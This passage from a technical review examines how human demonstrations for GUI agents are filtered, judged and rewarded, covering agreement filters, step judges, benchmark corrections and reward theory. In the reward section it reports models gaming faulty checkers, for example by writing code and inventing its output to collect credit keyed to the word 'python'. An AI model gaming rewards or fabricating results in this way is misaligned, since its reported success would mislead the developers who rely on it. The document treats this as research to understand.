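Cleaning begins when software turns raw signals into steps. *OpenCUA* merges events to remove jitter and most hesitation, and it takes each click's screenshot from before the pointer moved so that the image doesn't give away the answer. It keeps everything a person did on purpose. Scrolls in opposite directions also stay separate, so a shopper who scrolls past the price filters and back up leaves two steps, the first of them partly wasted. Pointer movements still make up about 9% of the actions recorded on Windows and macOS, and the merging rules don't distinguish those that open a menu from idle ones.

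The recording tool also lets annotators correct their own mistakes. Before uploading, they can see each action with a short video clip and the text of the element the software recorded as clicked. An annotator on a shopping task who sees "Under $100" there may notice a misclick. Annotators know better than any later reviewer what they meant to do. But they have little reason to cut a detour, because the project accepts imperfect steps and asks for long tasks.

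### Completion, length and format

Yang and colleagues pool seven public datasets of web and phone recordings, and drop whole recordings that are incomplete or have fewer than 3 or more than 50 steps. They also drop individual steps that combine several actions in a way their agent can't express. This leaves 19,000 recordings with 170,000 steps in total.

In *GUI-CC*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply stricter rules to GUIOdyssey, a collection of phone recordings. They needed clean sequences to test world models, which predict the next screen from the current screen and an action. They keep a recording only if it ends in success, has 5 to 20 steps and never repeats an action more than three times in a row. More than half of its steps must also be taps, typing or long presses.

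Such rules catch abandoned tasks and people who got stuck. The jacket recording passes all of them despite its detour, because it has five steps, ends on the right page and consists mostly of clicks and typing. A length rule can, however, discard a more efficient recording of the same task. Searching and then clicking on the $45 jacket takes two steps, which is below the minimum of five. It is also below Yang and colleagues' minimum of three, unless the action that declares the task finished counts as a step.

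A person or a program must also decide whether the task was completed. For trajectories produced by an agent, the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes a judge model that works through an ordered list of sub-tasks. For each step, it records which sub-task the step serves and whether that sub-task is now complete. Its verdicts agreed with human spot-checks on 94% of 320 trajectories. These records could in principle reveal a detour, since opening a page of shoes serves no sub-task of finding a jacket, but the Xiaomi team uses them only to keep or reject whole trajectories.

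Wei and colleagues report that people agreed with their completion judge on 87 of 100 agent-made trajectories. All 100 were trajectories the judge had accepted, so the figure does not measure how many good trajectories it rejected. Even a perfect completion judge would miss most flawed steps. In *WebSTAR*, more than half of the steps failed a grader's check even though every run had succeeded.

### Comparing the screens before and after an action

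A vision model can examine a single step by comparing the screen before and after the action. Developers ask the model two questions about the step, each of which reveals different flaws.

As one check, Fu and colleagues took the recordings that passed their rules and asked GPT-5.5 whether the action at each step could have caused the change that followed. In a typical failure, a tap on a search bar is followed immediately by a page of results, which means that the typing is missing. In another, a tap on an app's icon seems to open a page deep inside the app. In both cases the recording has lost a step, and an agent trained on it would learn the wrong effect for the tap.

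Fu and colleagues discard a whole trajectory if it contains a single implausible change. This suits a benchmark that needs unbroken sequences, but using it to clean step labels would discard many good steps along with the flawed ones. GUIOdyssey's recordings average about 15 steps. If the model flagged 5% of steps, spread at random, only 46% of 15-step recordings would survive. If it flagged 2%, 74% would survive.

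*UI-Mate* applies a similar check to human recordings but repairs them where possible. Simple rules first test whether the file is intact and whether each action has the right parameters. A model then checks that the task was completed and that each action fits the visible change. If a screenshot gives away the target, the team replaces it with an earlier frame. If it shows a partly rendered page, they use a later one. They recheck each repaired step, and they discard a recording only if they can't repair it or if the recording tool has contaminated it.

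The click on "Sale" passes this test because the link opens a sale page. An accidental tick on "Under $100" also passes, because the box was ticked. The *UI-Mate* pipeline may even make a useless click look better, because after validation a teacher model writes the reasoning for each step without changing the human action. The click on "Sale" would then come with a sensible-sounding argument for it.

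The other question is whether the change helped with the task. *OpenCUA* uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a "reflector" to answer it. The reflector compares the screens before and after the action, checks the action's code and written description, and labels the step correct, incorrect or redundant. Because its input includes the page of shoes, the reflector has a good chance of catching the click on "Sale".

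Its judgement is less reliable when the evidence appears later. Copying a price to the clipboard changes nothing on the screen, so it may look redundant until the person pastes it. A visit to the sale page might look useful until the person scrolls past a large banner and finds only shoes. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* measured how much the surrounding steps matter. A judge that looked at five screenshots at a time judged 73.4% of steps correctly, and one that received the whole run as a single block judged 75.4% correctly. Dividing the run into subgoals first, and judging each action by what followed within its subgoal, raised this to 81.2%. This system can also label an action as exploratory, which would fit the visit to "Sale" better than "correct" or "incorrect".

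### Agreement with a model's own choice

Yang and colleagues also compare each recorded action with ten predictions from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model given the same input as the agent and sampled with some randomness. A prediction matches if it has the recorded action type and, for a click, lands near the recorded point. They drop the step if fewer than three of the ten predictions match.

They then check the position of each click. Given a description of the target element, a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, draws a box around the element on the screenshot. They keep the step only if the recorded click lies inside the box. The same box is later the target in their matching reward, so a badly drawn box can distort both the filtering and the reward.

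The mistakes that the box check catches depend on the description, which another model wrote using the recorded action as a reference. That model could choose a different action if there was good reason. If the shopper ticked "Under $100" by mistake and the description names the "Under $50" box, the click falls outside that box and the step is discarded. If the description names the element that the shopper clicked, the mistake passes the check. The click on "Sale" also passes, because it landed on the "Sale" link.

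The two filters reduce 170,000 steps to 81,000, a loss of 52%. That is far more than the 11% to 20% of reference actions that may be wrong in AndroidControl, one of the seven sources. If 20% of all the steps were wrong and the filters caught every one, about 62% of the removed steps would still be sound. If 11% were wrong, 79% would be. These shares could be lower, because the other sources may have more wrong steps than AndroidControl. But many of the removed steps were probably correct but difficult, such as clicks on tiny icons, or had several good options and the model split its guesses among them.

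The number of trajectories also fell by about half, from 19,000 to 9,000, while their average length stayed at about nine steps. If the filters had removed 52% of steps at random, almost every nine-step trajectory would have kept at least one step, so the removed steps must be concentrated in certain trajectories. This may be because the model can't read some apps or source datasets, in which case the filters remove whole areas of work as well as individual mistakes.

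### Joint failure, followed by review

Leung and colleagues also look for disagreement between models and the recording, but they use it to choose which samples to review. They review those that Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1 all fail. They first replace each recorded click with the bounding box of the element it landed on, so that an agent doesn't fail for clicking a different part of the same button.

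The language model that diagnoses these samples also sees the three failed attempts, and it can propose a new instruction or a new reference action. People check only some of its proposals, so corrections may enter the benchmark unreviewed. The failed attempts are useful evidence because one of them may be the right action, but they could also bias the model, since three agents making the same mistake can make the human's action look wrong.

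### Loops and short detours

The remaining two procedures clean agent trajectories, so their performance on human recordings is unknown. The Xiaomi team looks for an action, or a short sequence of actions, repeated several times in a row. This rule would transfer easily to people who click again while a page loads, but it would also flag a shopper who clicks "+" three times to order four jackets.

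Wei and colleagues generate new trajectories by stopping a finished run partway and giving an agent a new task from that point. They use agents' runs as starting points only after people have checked them for obvious detours, and they keep the shortest run that passes. The steps before the stopping point were taken for the original task, so each is checked against the new one. A model proposes ten actions that would suit the new task, and the step is kept if at least one of them matches the action taken and fits the visible change. This is a more lenient form of agreement filtering because it requires one match in ten instead of three.

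For steps after the stopping point, a model checks whether the action was reasonable in context and whether it explains the change on the screen. This check removes misclicks, needless waits and short detours. It can miss a mistake if another part of the procedure rewrites the task to match what the agent did. For example, if the agent picks font size 19 when the task calls for 20, a model may rewrite the task to ask for 19. Mind2Web's reviewers similarly sometimes changed a description to fit the recording.

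### The jacket recording, check by check

The table applies each check to the click on "Sale" and to two versions of the price-filter error. In one, the shopper ticks "Under $100" by mistake. In the other, the shopper ticks "Under $50", but the software records the click inside the neighbouring box.

| Check | Click on "Sale" | Shopper ticks the wrong box | Software records the wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|
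| Merging and earlier screenshots | Passes | Passes, unless the annotator notices | Passes, unless the annotator notices |
| Completion, length and format | Passes | Passes, if the jacket costs under $50 | Passes |
| Could the action cause the change? | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Did the change help? | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| Agreement in three of ten predictions | Depends on the model's own habits | Caught, if the boxes are far enough apart | Caught, if the boxes are far enough apart |
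| Click inside the described element | Passes | Caught, if the description names "Under $50" | Caught, if the description names "Under $50" |
| Failure by three agents, then review | Reviewed only if all three avoid "Sale" | Probably reviewed | Probably reviewed |
| Scan for repeated actions | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Was the action reasonable in context? | Uncertain | Probably caught | Probably caught |

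Recorder errors are the easiest to find because they make the recording inconsistent. The click on "Sale" causes no inconsistency, so a check can catch it only by assessing whether the click was useful or whether models would have made it.

A simple rule could find this detour without a model by flagging every run of steps that returns to an earlier screen. Steps 1 and 2 start and end on the home page, so the rest of the recording would still work without them. But some of the flagged runs would be necessary. A shopper comparing two jackets may open one, go back and open the other, and cutting the first visit would remove half of the comparison. The rule would also miss the detour if the shopper had searched directly from the page of shoes, without returning to the home page.

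### The blind spot of agreement filters

An agreement filter measures how likely a model is to take the recorded action, which is a poor guide to whether the action helps. The next table shows the consequences for a few invented probabilities. The third column gives the chance of at least three matches in ten predictions. The last column gives the chance that three agents all fail to match, if they choose independently and each matches with the probability shown.

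| Recorded action | Model's probability of taking it | Kept by the agreement filter | Sent to review after joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclick on "Gift cards" | 2% | 0.1% | 94% |
| Efficient keyboard shortcut that few people use | 5% | 1% | 86% |
| Going back from the page of shoes | 20% | 32% | 51% |
| Click on "Sale" | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| Wasteful habit that the model shares | 70% | 99.8% | 3% |

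The filter works well on the misclick, but it is about 40 times as likely to keep the click on "Sale" as to keep the efficient shortcut. It can also keep the step that enters a detour and delete the step that leaves it. This could happen if the page of shoes has its own search box, because a model may be more likely to search from there than to go back, which makes going back look unusual.

Changing the threshold doesn't help. To remove shared habits, a developer might require eight matches out of ten. The habit in the last row would still pass 38% of the time, while a sound action that the model takes half the time would pass only 5% of the time.

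The flaws that survive agreement filtering are also the ones that a matching reward teaches best, because group-relative training mostly amplifies what the agent already tends to do. If the filtering model and the agent have similar habits, the filter mostly removes flaws that the agent was unlikely to learn from this training anyway. Agreement filtering makes more sense before supervised fine-tuning, which can teach the agent those flaws too.

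Joint failure is also poor at catching shared habits, which rarely reach the reviewer. It handles the unusual shortcut much better, because a step that fails to match is reviewed rather than deleted. The figures in the last column are low estimates if the agents tend to make the same choices. If all three always acted alike, the click on "Sale" would go to review 75% of the time and the shared habit 30%.

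A model that judges usefulness may also share these habits. If it would have clicked "Sale" itself, it may rate the click as reasonable. But its input includes the resulting page, which contains only shoes, while a model predicting the next action has only the first screen.

### How accurate are automatic judges?

*CUARewardBench* tests step judges on 346 actions from desktop agents' runs. Human annotators labelled 182 good and 164 bad. They chose important steps and looked for difficult cases, meaning good actions that weren't obvious and bad ones that seemed sensible.

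The benchmark includes a simplified version of the reflector's instructions from *OpenCUA*. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* reports that GPT-5 judges 77.7% of the steps correctly with these instructions, accepting 92.3% of the good steps but catching only 61.6% of the bad ones. With instructions from another project, SE-WSM, it catches 86.0% of the bad steps but accepts only 64.8% of the good ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from the previous generation, scores 52.0% with the reflector's instructions, which is close to chance. The wording of the instructions therefore matters as much as the choice of model. None of these figures is the accuracy of *OpenCUA*'s own reflector, which used a different model and the full instructions.

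Nearly half of the benchmark's steps are bad, but perhaps closer to 11% of steps in human recordings are. The table shows how the same judges would classify 1,000 recorded steps, 110 of them bad, if they were as accurate on recordings as on the benchmark.

| Judge | Bad steps caught, of 110 | Good steps rejected, of 890 | Bad share of the steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reflector's instructions | 40 | 44 | 7.6% |
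| GPT-5, reflector's instructions | 68 | 69 | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, judging by subgoal | 81 | 102 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5, SE-WSM's instructions | 95 | 313 | 2.6% |

The second judge would cut the share of bad steps by more than half, but half of the steps it rejected would be good. The last judge would reject more than three good steps for every bad one.

*CUARewardBench* proposes combining judges by using several models and several sets of instructions, and accepting a verdict only when it is unanimous. These verdicts are correct for 81.7% of the steps judged good and 85.1% of the steps judged bad. Presumably the judges disagree on some steps, and a person would need to review those.

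The benchmark's published accuracy figures largely exclude detours and unhelpful exploratory clicks, the flaws that matter most here. The benchmark calls a step correct if it makes success more likely, incorrect if it makes success less likely, and redundant if it makes no difference. The click on "Sale" is redundant, since the shopper can go back. The benchmark leaves out most redundant steps because its annotators found them much harder to identify reliably and less harmful. Redundant steps may be less harmful when an agent is completing a task, but a matching reward gives full credit for copying them.

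CUAStepBench is closer to real data cleaning because it labels every step of each run, across 177 applications. The same subgoal-based judge has the best overall result there, but it finds only 57.0% of the bad steps, and only 30.9% of the steps it flags are bad. Another judge, built on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, is right about 67.7% of the steps it flags but finds only 12.7% of the bad steps.

The drop from *CUARewardBench* is partly due to bad steps being rarer. One judge tested on CUAStepBench finds 88.7% of the bad steps with a precision of 11.2%, which is possible only if at most about 13% of all steps are bad. That limit is close to the 11% assumed in the table, where the subgoal-based judge should find 73% of the bad steps and about 44% of its flags should be correct. Its actual recall and precision are both lower, so it also seems to judge complete runs less accurately than selected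 steps.

Both benchmarks consist of agents' runs, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on human recordings. Judges may be less accurate on human recordings because these don't include a stated reason for each action, as agents' runs do, unless a model makes one up afterwards. The best-performing judge uses these reasons to divide a run into subgoals.

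## Does cleaning demonstrations produce better agents, and what does it lose?

When demonstrations are used as a test, correcting a wrong reference action can raise an agent's score without changing the agent, because some actions previously marked as failures now count as successes. Cleaning can make the agent itself better only if the agent is trained on the cleaned demonstrations, and there is less evidence that this works.

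### Higher scores for the same agents

Leung and colleagues scored five agents on AndroidControl's hard tasks in three ways. The first used the original labels and compared the agent's click with the recorded point. The second accepted any click inside the recorded element's box. The third kept the box rule and also applied their corrections to the tasks and reference actions.

| Agent | Original | Box rule | Box rule and corrections | Points added by the box rule | Points added by the corrections |
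|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% | 11.5 | 6.2 |

The box rule adds more than the corrections do for every agent, and it accounts for about two-thirds of Qwen3-VL-235B's gain. It fixes a fault in the scoring, not in the annotator's choice of action.

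Something besides the box rule probably helped Qwen3-VL-235B. The rule affects only where clicks may land, so the share of steps with the right type of action should stay the same. That share changes by at most 2.1 points for the other four agents, but rises from 67.3% to 82.9% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Perhaps the prompt or the program that reads the model's output changed between the two runs.

The percentages are also probably shares of steps, not of tasks, even though Leung and colleagues define success as getting every step of a task right. After the corrections, Qwen3-VL-235B chooses the right type of action on 88.2% of steps. With 5.5 steps per task and errors spread at random, it would get all the types right in only about half of the tasks, which is well below the reported 76.5%.

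The corrections favour some agents over others. They apply only to samples that Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and a GUI-R1 model all failed, so they can raise these three agents' scores but can't lower them. Any other agent that matched the original label on one of these samples can lose credit. The three also keep any credit they earned by matching a flawed reference. Yet Magma-R1, which played no part in the selection, gained most from the corrections, so this bias can't fully explain the gains.

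Under the box rule, Qwen3-VL-235B failed 28.3% of samples, so jointly failed samples can hardly have made up a larger share. This supports the lower reading of the audit, in which about 21% of all samples have a fault and about 11% have a wrong reference action. If the reviewers corrected all the faulty samples, Qwen3-VL-235B passed fewer than one in four of them after correction. Many of these steps may have been hard as well as badly labelled, or many proposed corrections may never have reached the benchmark.

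Yang and colleagues cleaned AndroidControl by deleting 102 of 500 samples instead of correcting them. On the remaining 398, GUI-R1-3B scores 40.0% and GUI-R1-7B scores 39.7% when given only the overall task. These scores are 14 and 18 points lower than on Leung and colleagues' corrected version in what appears to be the same setting. The two teams used different samples and matching rules, which evidently affect the score more than the corrections do.

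Deleting samples can also make a test easier. An agent that gets 250 of 500 samples right scores 50%. If it failed all 102 deleted samples, its score rises to 62.8% after the deletion, even if some of those samples were sound but difficult.

### Training on filtered recordings

Yang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on filtered and unfiltered data. The table shows how much filtering improved its results on AndroidControl when the model received only the overall task.

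| Training stage | Right on the first attempt | Right at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.5 points | +6.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.5 points | +3.7 points |

On 398 test steps, fine-tuning gained about 18 and 25 steps, and reinforcement learning about 2 and 15. The model learned more from less data, since the filters discarded roughly half of it at each stage.

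Only the fine-tuning result is relevant to flawed steps, because the reinforcement-learning filter doesn't check for errors. The filter removes some early steps because many recordings begin on similar screens, and some phone recordings because they outnumber web recordings.

Even the fine-tuning result doesn't isolate the effect of human mistakes, because the filters remove both errors by annotators and recorders and mismatches between the recorded click positions and the reasoning a language model wrote for each step. The test may also favour the filtered data, since Qwen3-VL-32B both screened the test labels and checked click positions in the training data.

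These gains are in matching recorded steps, and they may lead to few extra completed tasks. In other experiments by Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on the filtered data raised its first-attempt step accuracy on AndroidControl from 36.4% to 45.7%. Its success on AndroidWorld, a test with live phone apps, rose only from 3.5% to 5.2%, or two more tasks out of 115. When the team added training examples without written reasoning, step accuracy stayed almost the same, at 45.5%, but success on AndroidWorld more than doubled to 11.3%.

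Step accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with live success across checkpoints from the team's reinforcement-learning runs. A gain of 4.5 points in step accuracy is therefore a good sign, but we can't tell from it how many more tasks the agent would finish.

He and colleagues' *WebSTAR* experiment is still the best live evidence for removing bad steps, but it used agent runs. Human recordings probably have fewer bad steps than those runs did, so cleaning them is likely to help less.

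### Magma-R1: 2,400 samples against 31,000

Leung and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the quality of data matters more than its quantity. They trained Magma-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 2,400 selected samples for about $60 in computing. On the hard tasks of their corrected benchmark, it scores 75.3%, compared with 70.7% for InfiGUI-R1, which was trained on more than 31,000 original samples.

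But Magma-R1 also had a different reward. For a click at distance d from the recorded point, it receives

> exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. A near miss therefore earns partial credit. Leung and colleagues also changed the sampling. Clicks vastly outnumber typing and scrolling in the recordings, so they drew a fixed proportion of each type of action for every training batch. Either change could have produced the lead of 4.6 points without any cleaning.

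Whether Magma-R1 beats InfiGUI-R1 also depends on the scoring. It trails by 1.4 points on the original benchmark, but leads by 1.5 under the box rule and by 4.6 after the corrections. Magma-R1 could show this pattern because clean data taught it better actions, but also because its training samples overlapped with the test.

The source of Magma-R1's training samples is unclear. Leung and colleagues say they selected them from AndroidControl-Curated, the corrected benchmark, but their pseudocode draws them from the original dataset. If the samples came from the corrected benchmark, the comparison is fair only if the test excludes them. If they came from the original data, Magma-R1 may never have trained on corrected labels, and its results would be weak evidence about the effect of cleaning.

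### What to do with a flawed step

After a check flags the click on "Sale", a developer can delete it, mask it, relabel it or use it to teach recovery. The table shows what an agent can still learn from the jacket recording after each treatment.

| Treatment | Lesson on the home page at the start of the task | Lesson on the page of shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recording unchanged | Click "Sale" | Go back |
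| Delete only the click | None | Go back, with no history to explain the page |
| Delete the whole detour | Search | None |
| Mask the click | None | Go back |
| Relabel the click | Search | Go back |
| Mask the click and explain the mistake | None | Go back, with reasoning that identifies the mistake |

Masking stops the agent from learning the click on "Sale" but gives it no other action to learn at that step, because the demonstrator searched only after the failed visit to the sale page.

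Deleting the whole detour moves the search to the start of the task, where the agent needs it, but removes the example of leaving a wrong page. The deletion is safe only if the detour changed nothing on the site. If the shopper had switched the currency to euros on the sale page, the later screens would show prices in euros for no apparent reason. If the site was unchanged, a developer could keep a masked copy of the recording to teach the recovery and a shortened copy to teach the direct route.

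Relabelling gives the agent both lessons, but someone has to know the better action. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes relabelling an agent's failed runs. An annotator replays the run, finds the first important mistake and supplies the right action with a short reason. Later mistakes usually follow from the first, so correcting that one saves effort. The original mistake stays in the history, and the team uses it as a starting point for recording recoveries.

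During other runs, a teacher model scores each step. After several low scores in a row, it takes over for a limited number of steps, leads the agent back to a workable path and returns control. The finished agent completes 78.9% of AndroidWorld's tasks, but that result reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much the corrected steps contributed.

*OpenCUA* combines masking with reasoning that explains the mistake. In one experiment, the team compared two kinds of reasoning by training Qwen2-VL-7B on 17,000 recordings with each. The model completed 11.5% of OSWorld's tasks with short reasoning in the style of an earlier project and 15.3% with the fuller reasoning, a difference of about 14 tasks out of 369.

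The team suspects that better self-correction explains the gain, but the experiment can't confirm this because the fuller reasoning also includes more planning and more memory of earlier steps. Its writer also had extra help from a red marker and an enlarged image of the target for each click. In another comparison, mixing three levels of detail in the reasoning, instead of using one, raised success from 13.1% to 18.5%. This larger gain came from changing the format of the reasoning rather than the treatment of errors.

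### Human mistakes and the agent's own

People and agents tend to make different mistakes, which may limit what an agent can learn from human recoveries. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* compares the errors in training data with those that 12 agents made on OSWorld. The errors in the training data are mostly simple slips that are visible at once. The agents more often planned badly or misjudged their progress, and sometimes the problem became apparent only several steps later.

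The researchers built a test called GUI-RobustEval from about 1,500 failed runs. Experts found the action that caused each failure and fixed any unrelated mistakes before it. The test replays a run up to a chosen point after the error, then lets a new agent take over. Its 1,216 cases cover 11 types of error, and it measures whether the agent notices the problem immediately and whether it finishes the task.

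Recovering from an error becomes harder as more steps pass. OpenCUA-7B, whose training data includes explained human mistakes, finishes 30.3% of tasks when it takes over one step after the error and 19.0% when it takes over five steps after. Errors in planning or in judging progress are much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks.

The researchers also compared recovery examples from people with those from agents. In each run, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 steps, changing only the mixture. The human steps came from the *OpenCUA* dataset. A reflection step is one in which the reasoning recognises a problem and responds to it.

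| Training data | Notices the error | Finishes after the error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps, no reflection | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human steps, including 10% reflection on human errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90% human steps, 10% reflection on agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' steps only, including 10% reflection on agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

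Reflection on human errors adds 0.8 points on OSWorld, or about three tasks, while reflection on agents' errors adds 3.5 points, or about 13 tasks. When the shopper leaves the page of shoes, that is a typical human recovery, because the mistake is obvious as soon as the page loads. An agent that has misunderstood the task needs to learn a different kind of recovery.

The source of the errors may not explain the entire difference, because the agents' recoveries could have helped partly by being better suited to the test. They came from Ubuntu and Windows machines that the researchers had set up like two existing benchmarks, one of them OSWorld. About three-quarters of the public *OpenCUA* recordings come from Windows and macOS, and *OpenCUA* reports that models trained on Ubuntu recordings do better on OSWorld. A model had also written advice on how the agents could recover in each case.

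Adding reflection steps helps only up to a point. When the researchers varied the share of reflection steps in the agent-made data, 10% worked best, with 21.4% success on OSWorld. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflection steps. In some failed runs, the agent wasted its limited steps by reflecting too much. Developers therefore have little reason to keep many human detours just to teach recovery.

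### What filtering can remove

Deleting recordings shrinks the dataset, which can lower performance. *OpenCUA* reports that average performance rose by 72% when the number of Ubuntu recordings increased from 3,000 to 10,000, and by 125% when the number of Windows and macOS recordings increased from 3,000 to 14,000. If performance followed a smooth power law between those points, deleting half the recordings at random would cut it by 27% to 31%.

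Yang and colleagues discarded about half of the steps in their data and still improved the fine-tuned model, so the discarded steps must have done more harm than good overall. Some of them could still have been useful, since the improvement is an average.

Filtering can remove rare correct actions, and gains in overall step accuracy can hide the loss. If 2% of steps require a long press and filtering removes every example of one, an agent that never learns the action loses at most 2 points of step accuracy, which a gain of 4.5 points elsewhere would hide. But if long presses were spread at random, about 17% of nine-step tasks would need at least one, and the agent would fail all of those tasks unless another route existed. In Yang and colleagues' filtered data, about 60% of actions are clicks and long presses are rare, but these figures don't show whether the filter made long presses rarer.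 Balanced sampling like that used for Magma-R1 can repeat the remaining examples but can't restore deleted ones.

Filtering can also remove the hard steps an agent could learn most from. Yang and colleagues train one of their agents from Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model they use for agreement filtering, so that agent mainly practises what it can already do.

The results are consistent with such a loss but don't establish it. This agent gained 9.5 points on AndroidControl, while the other three gained between 12.8 and 20.9. But it started with the highest score, which left less room for improvement. On live websites it gained 8.7 points, more than the 4.0 that a smaller model from the same family gained.

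Agreement filters can also delete recovery steps, and an experiment in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* gives a rough measure of how much losing them would hurt an agent. When the researchers replaced the human reflection steps with ordinary human steps, success on OSWorld fell by 0.8 points and recovery on GUI-RobustEval fell by 1.1. These drops are small, but they come from supervised fine-tuning, and a reward for matching demonstrated steps might produce different ones.

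Discarding whole recordings removes more, because a failed run can contain many sound steps and a good recovery. The same researchers therefore select correct steps from both failed and successful runs. They train the agent only on these steps and keep the earlier mistakes in its history.

Yang and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring about variety. Filtering improved the agent's accuracy over four attempts by 6.3 points, compared with 4.5 points for its first-attempt accuracy. If filtering had narrowed the agent's choices, the four-attempt gain should have been the smaller one. However, their test accepts only the recorded action at each step, so an agent could have lost the ability to reach the jacket through the menu without scoring lower, as long as the recorded shopper had used the search box.

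## Can the reward be designed to tolerate flawed steps that remain?

Even careful filtering leaves some flawed steps in the data, so developers want a reward that does little harm on those steps. Most published remedies address a different problem with matching rewards: valid alternatives to the reference action earn nothing. These remedies may not help when the reference action itself is wrong.

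Suppose the agent samples eight actions on the shop's home page: four searches, two clicks on the main menu and two clicks on "Sale". Searching and opening the menu both advance the task. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measure how informative a reward is with a single number, known as Youden's index:

> J = share of valid actions that earn credit − share of invalid actions that earn credit

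A perfect reward has J = 1, and one that ignores quality has J = 0. The table gives J for the eight samples under three possible recordings.

| Recorded action | Valid actions credited | Invalid actions credited | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | +0.67 |
| Open the menu | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 | +0.33 |
| Click "Sale" | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 | −1.00 |

Let b be the probability that the agent does something invalid. Rad and colleagues show that under group-relative training it changes at the rate

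> −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, b shrinks towards zero, and errors in the reward only slow this down. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect reward. If J is negative, b grows until invalid actions take over. When they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

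Their model gives every valid action the same chance of credit, but a matching reward doesn't, so the values in the table are only a guide. The signs are more dependable, because a valid reference can't make J negative, however many alternatives go uncredited, and a flawed reference can't make it positive. A remedy for flawed steps therefore has to change which action earns the credit.

### How much wrong credit can training absorb?

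A dataset's average J can be well above zero even if J is negative on its flawed screens. Training on the sound screens may then make up for the flawed ones, because the model uses the same parameters for all screens.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one study, researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were inverted. It learned nothing at 50%, where J is zero because right and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. A model from another family collapsed when 30% of the questions had inverted rewards.

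Other studies in the survey found less tolerance for wrong rewards. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers, rather than of whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. False credit also seems to do more harm than false denial. At J = 0.3, a programming model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false credit and 16.0 when most were false denials, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. So there is no universal safe error rate, although an 11% rate of wrong references is well below the point at which random errors stop learning altogether.

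Flawed references aren't random, however. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the model writes. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker into which they had built specific faults:

- When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually caught up with clean training.
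- When it accepted wrong answers close to the right one, almost every answer earned credit by about step 50, and progress stopped at a mediocre level.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off early.
- When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model began writing code and inventing the output.

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% in the last case, compared with 85.6% under clean training. With "Certainly" as the trigger word, it levelled off at 64.3%. The low initial rate of false credit did not predict the damage, which depended on how often the model already used the trigger word, multiplied by the average advantage of answers containing it.

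By that measure, a flawed reference is usually less dangerous than a faulty keyword check. "Python" earned credit on every problem, but a click on "Sale" earns credit only on screens where an annotator made that click, so an agent that clicked "Sale" everywhere would lose far more reward than it gained. Flawed references are more like wrong answers to particular questions. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy gradually, whereas random numbers caused a collapse. A plausible detour such as the click on "Sale" resembles the model's own mistakes. A habit that recurs across many recordings, such as a needless wait whenever a page looks unfinished, is more dangerous than a single detour because the agent can learn it as a general rule, though it is still less dangerous than a faulty keyword check.

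All of this evidence comes from single answers rather than sequences of clicks. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured how a checker's errors affect agent training.

### What matching can guarantee about live success

Yang and colleagues deal with sequences directly. They ask when a high matching score on recorded screens implies success on live tasks, and they prove the bound

> live success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − U)

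H is the maximum number of steps. M is the matching score, the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action. U is the average probability that it takes a valid action other than the recorded one. C measures drift as the largest factor by which the agent visits any screen more often, at a given step, than that screen appears in the recordings.

The argument assumes that a task fails only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. On the recorded screens, the chance of an invalid action is 1 − M − U. In live use, the agent may visit the risky screens up to C times as often as in the recordings, and it has H chances to take an invalid action.

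The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose to predict anything. If every recording has five steps on five different screens, each screen makes up a fifth of its recording. An agent that retraces the recordings exactly is certain to be on each screen at the right moment, so C is already 5. Invalid actions on 2% of screens then lower the guaranteed success rate to 50%, and invalid actions on 4% lower it to zero. The bound also requires every screen the agent encounters to appear in the recordings, which live websites can't satisfy.

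It also depends on the assumption that the recorded action is always valid. Without that assumption, the bound needs another term:

> live success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − U + F)

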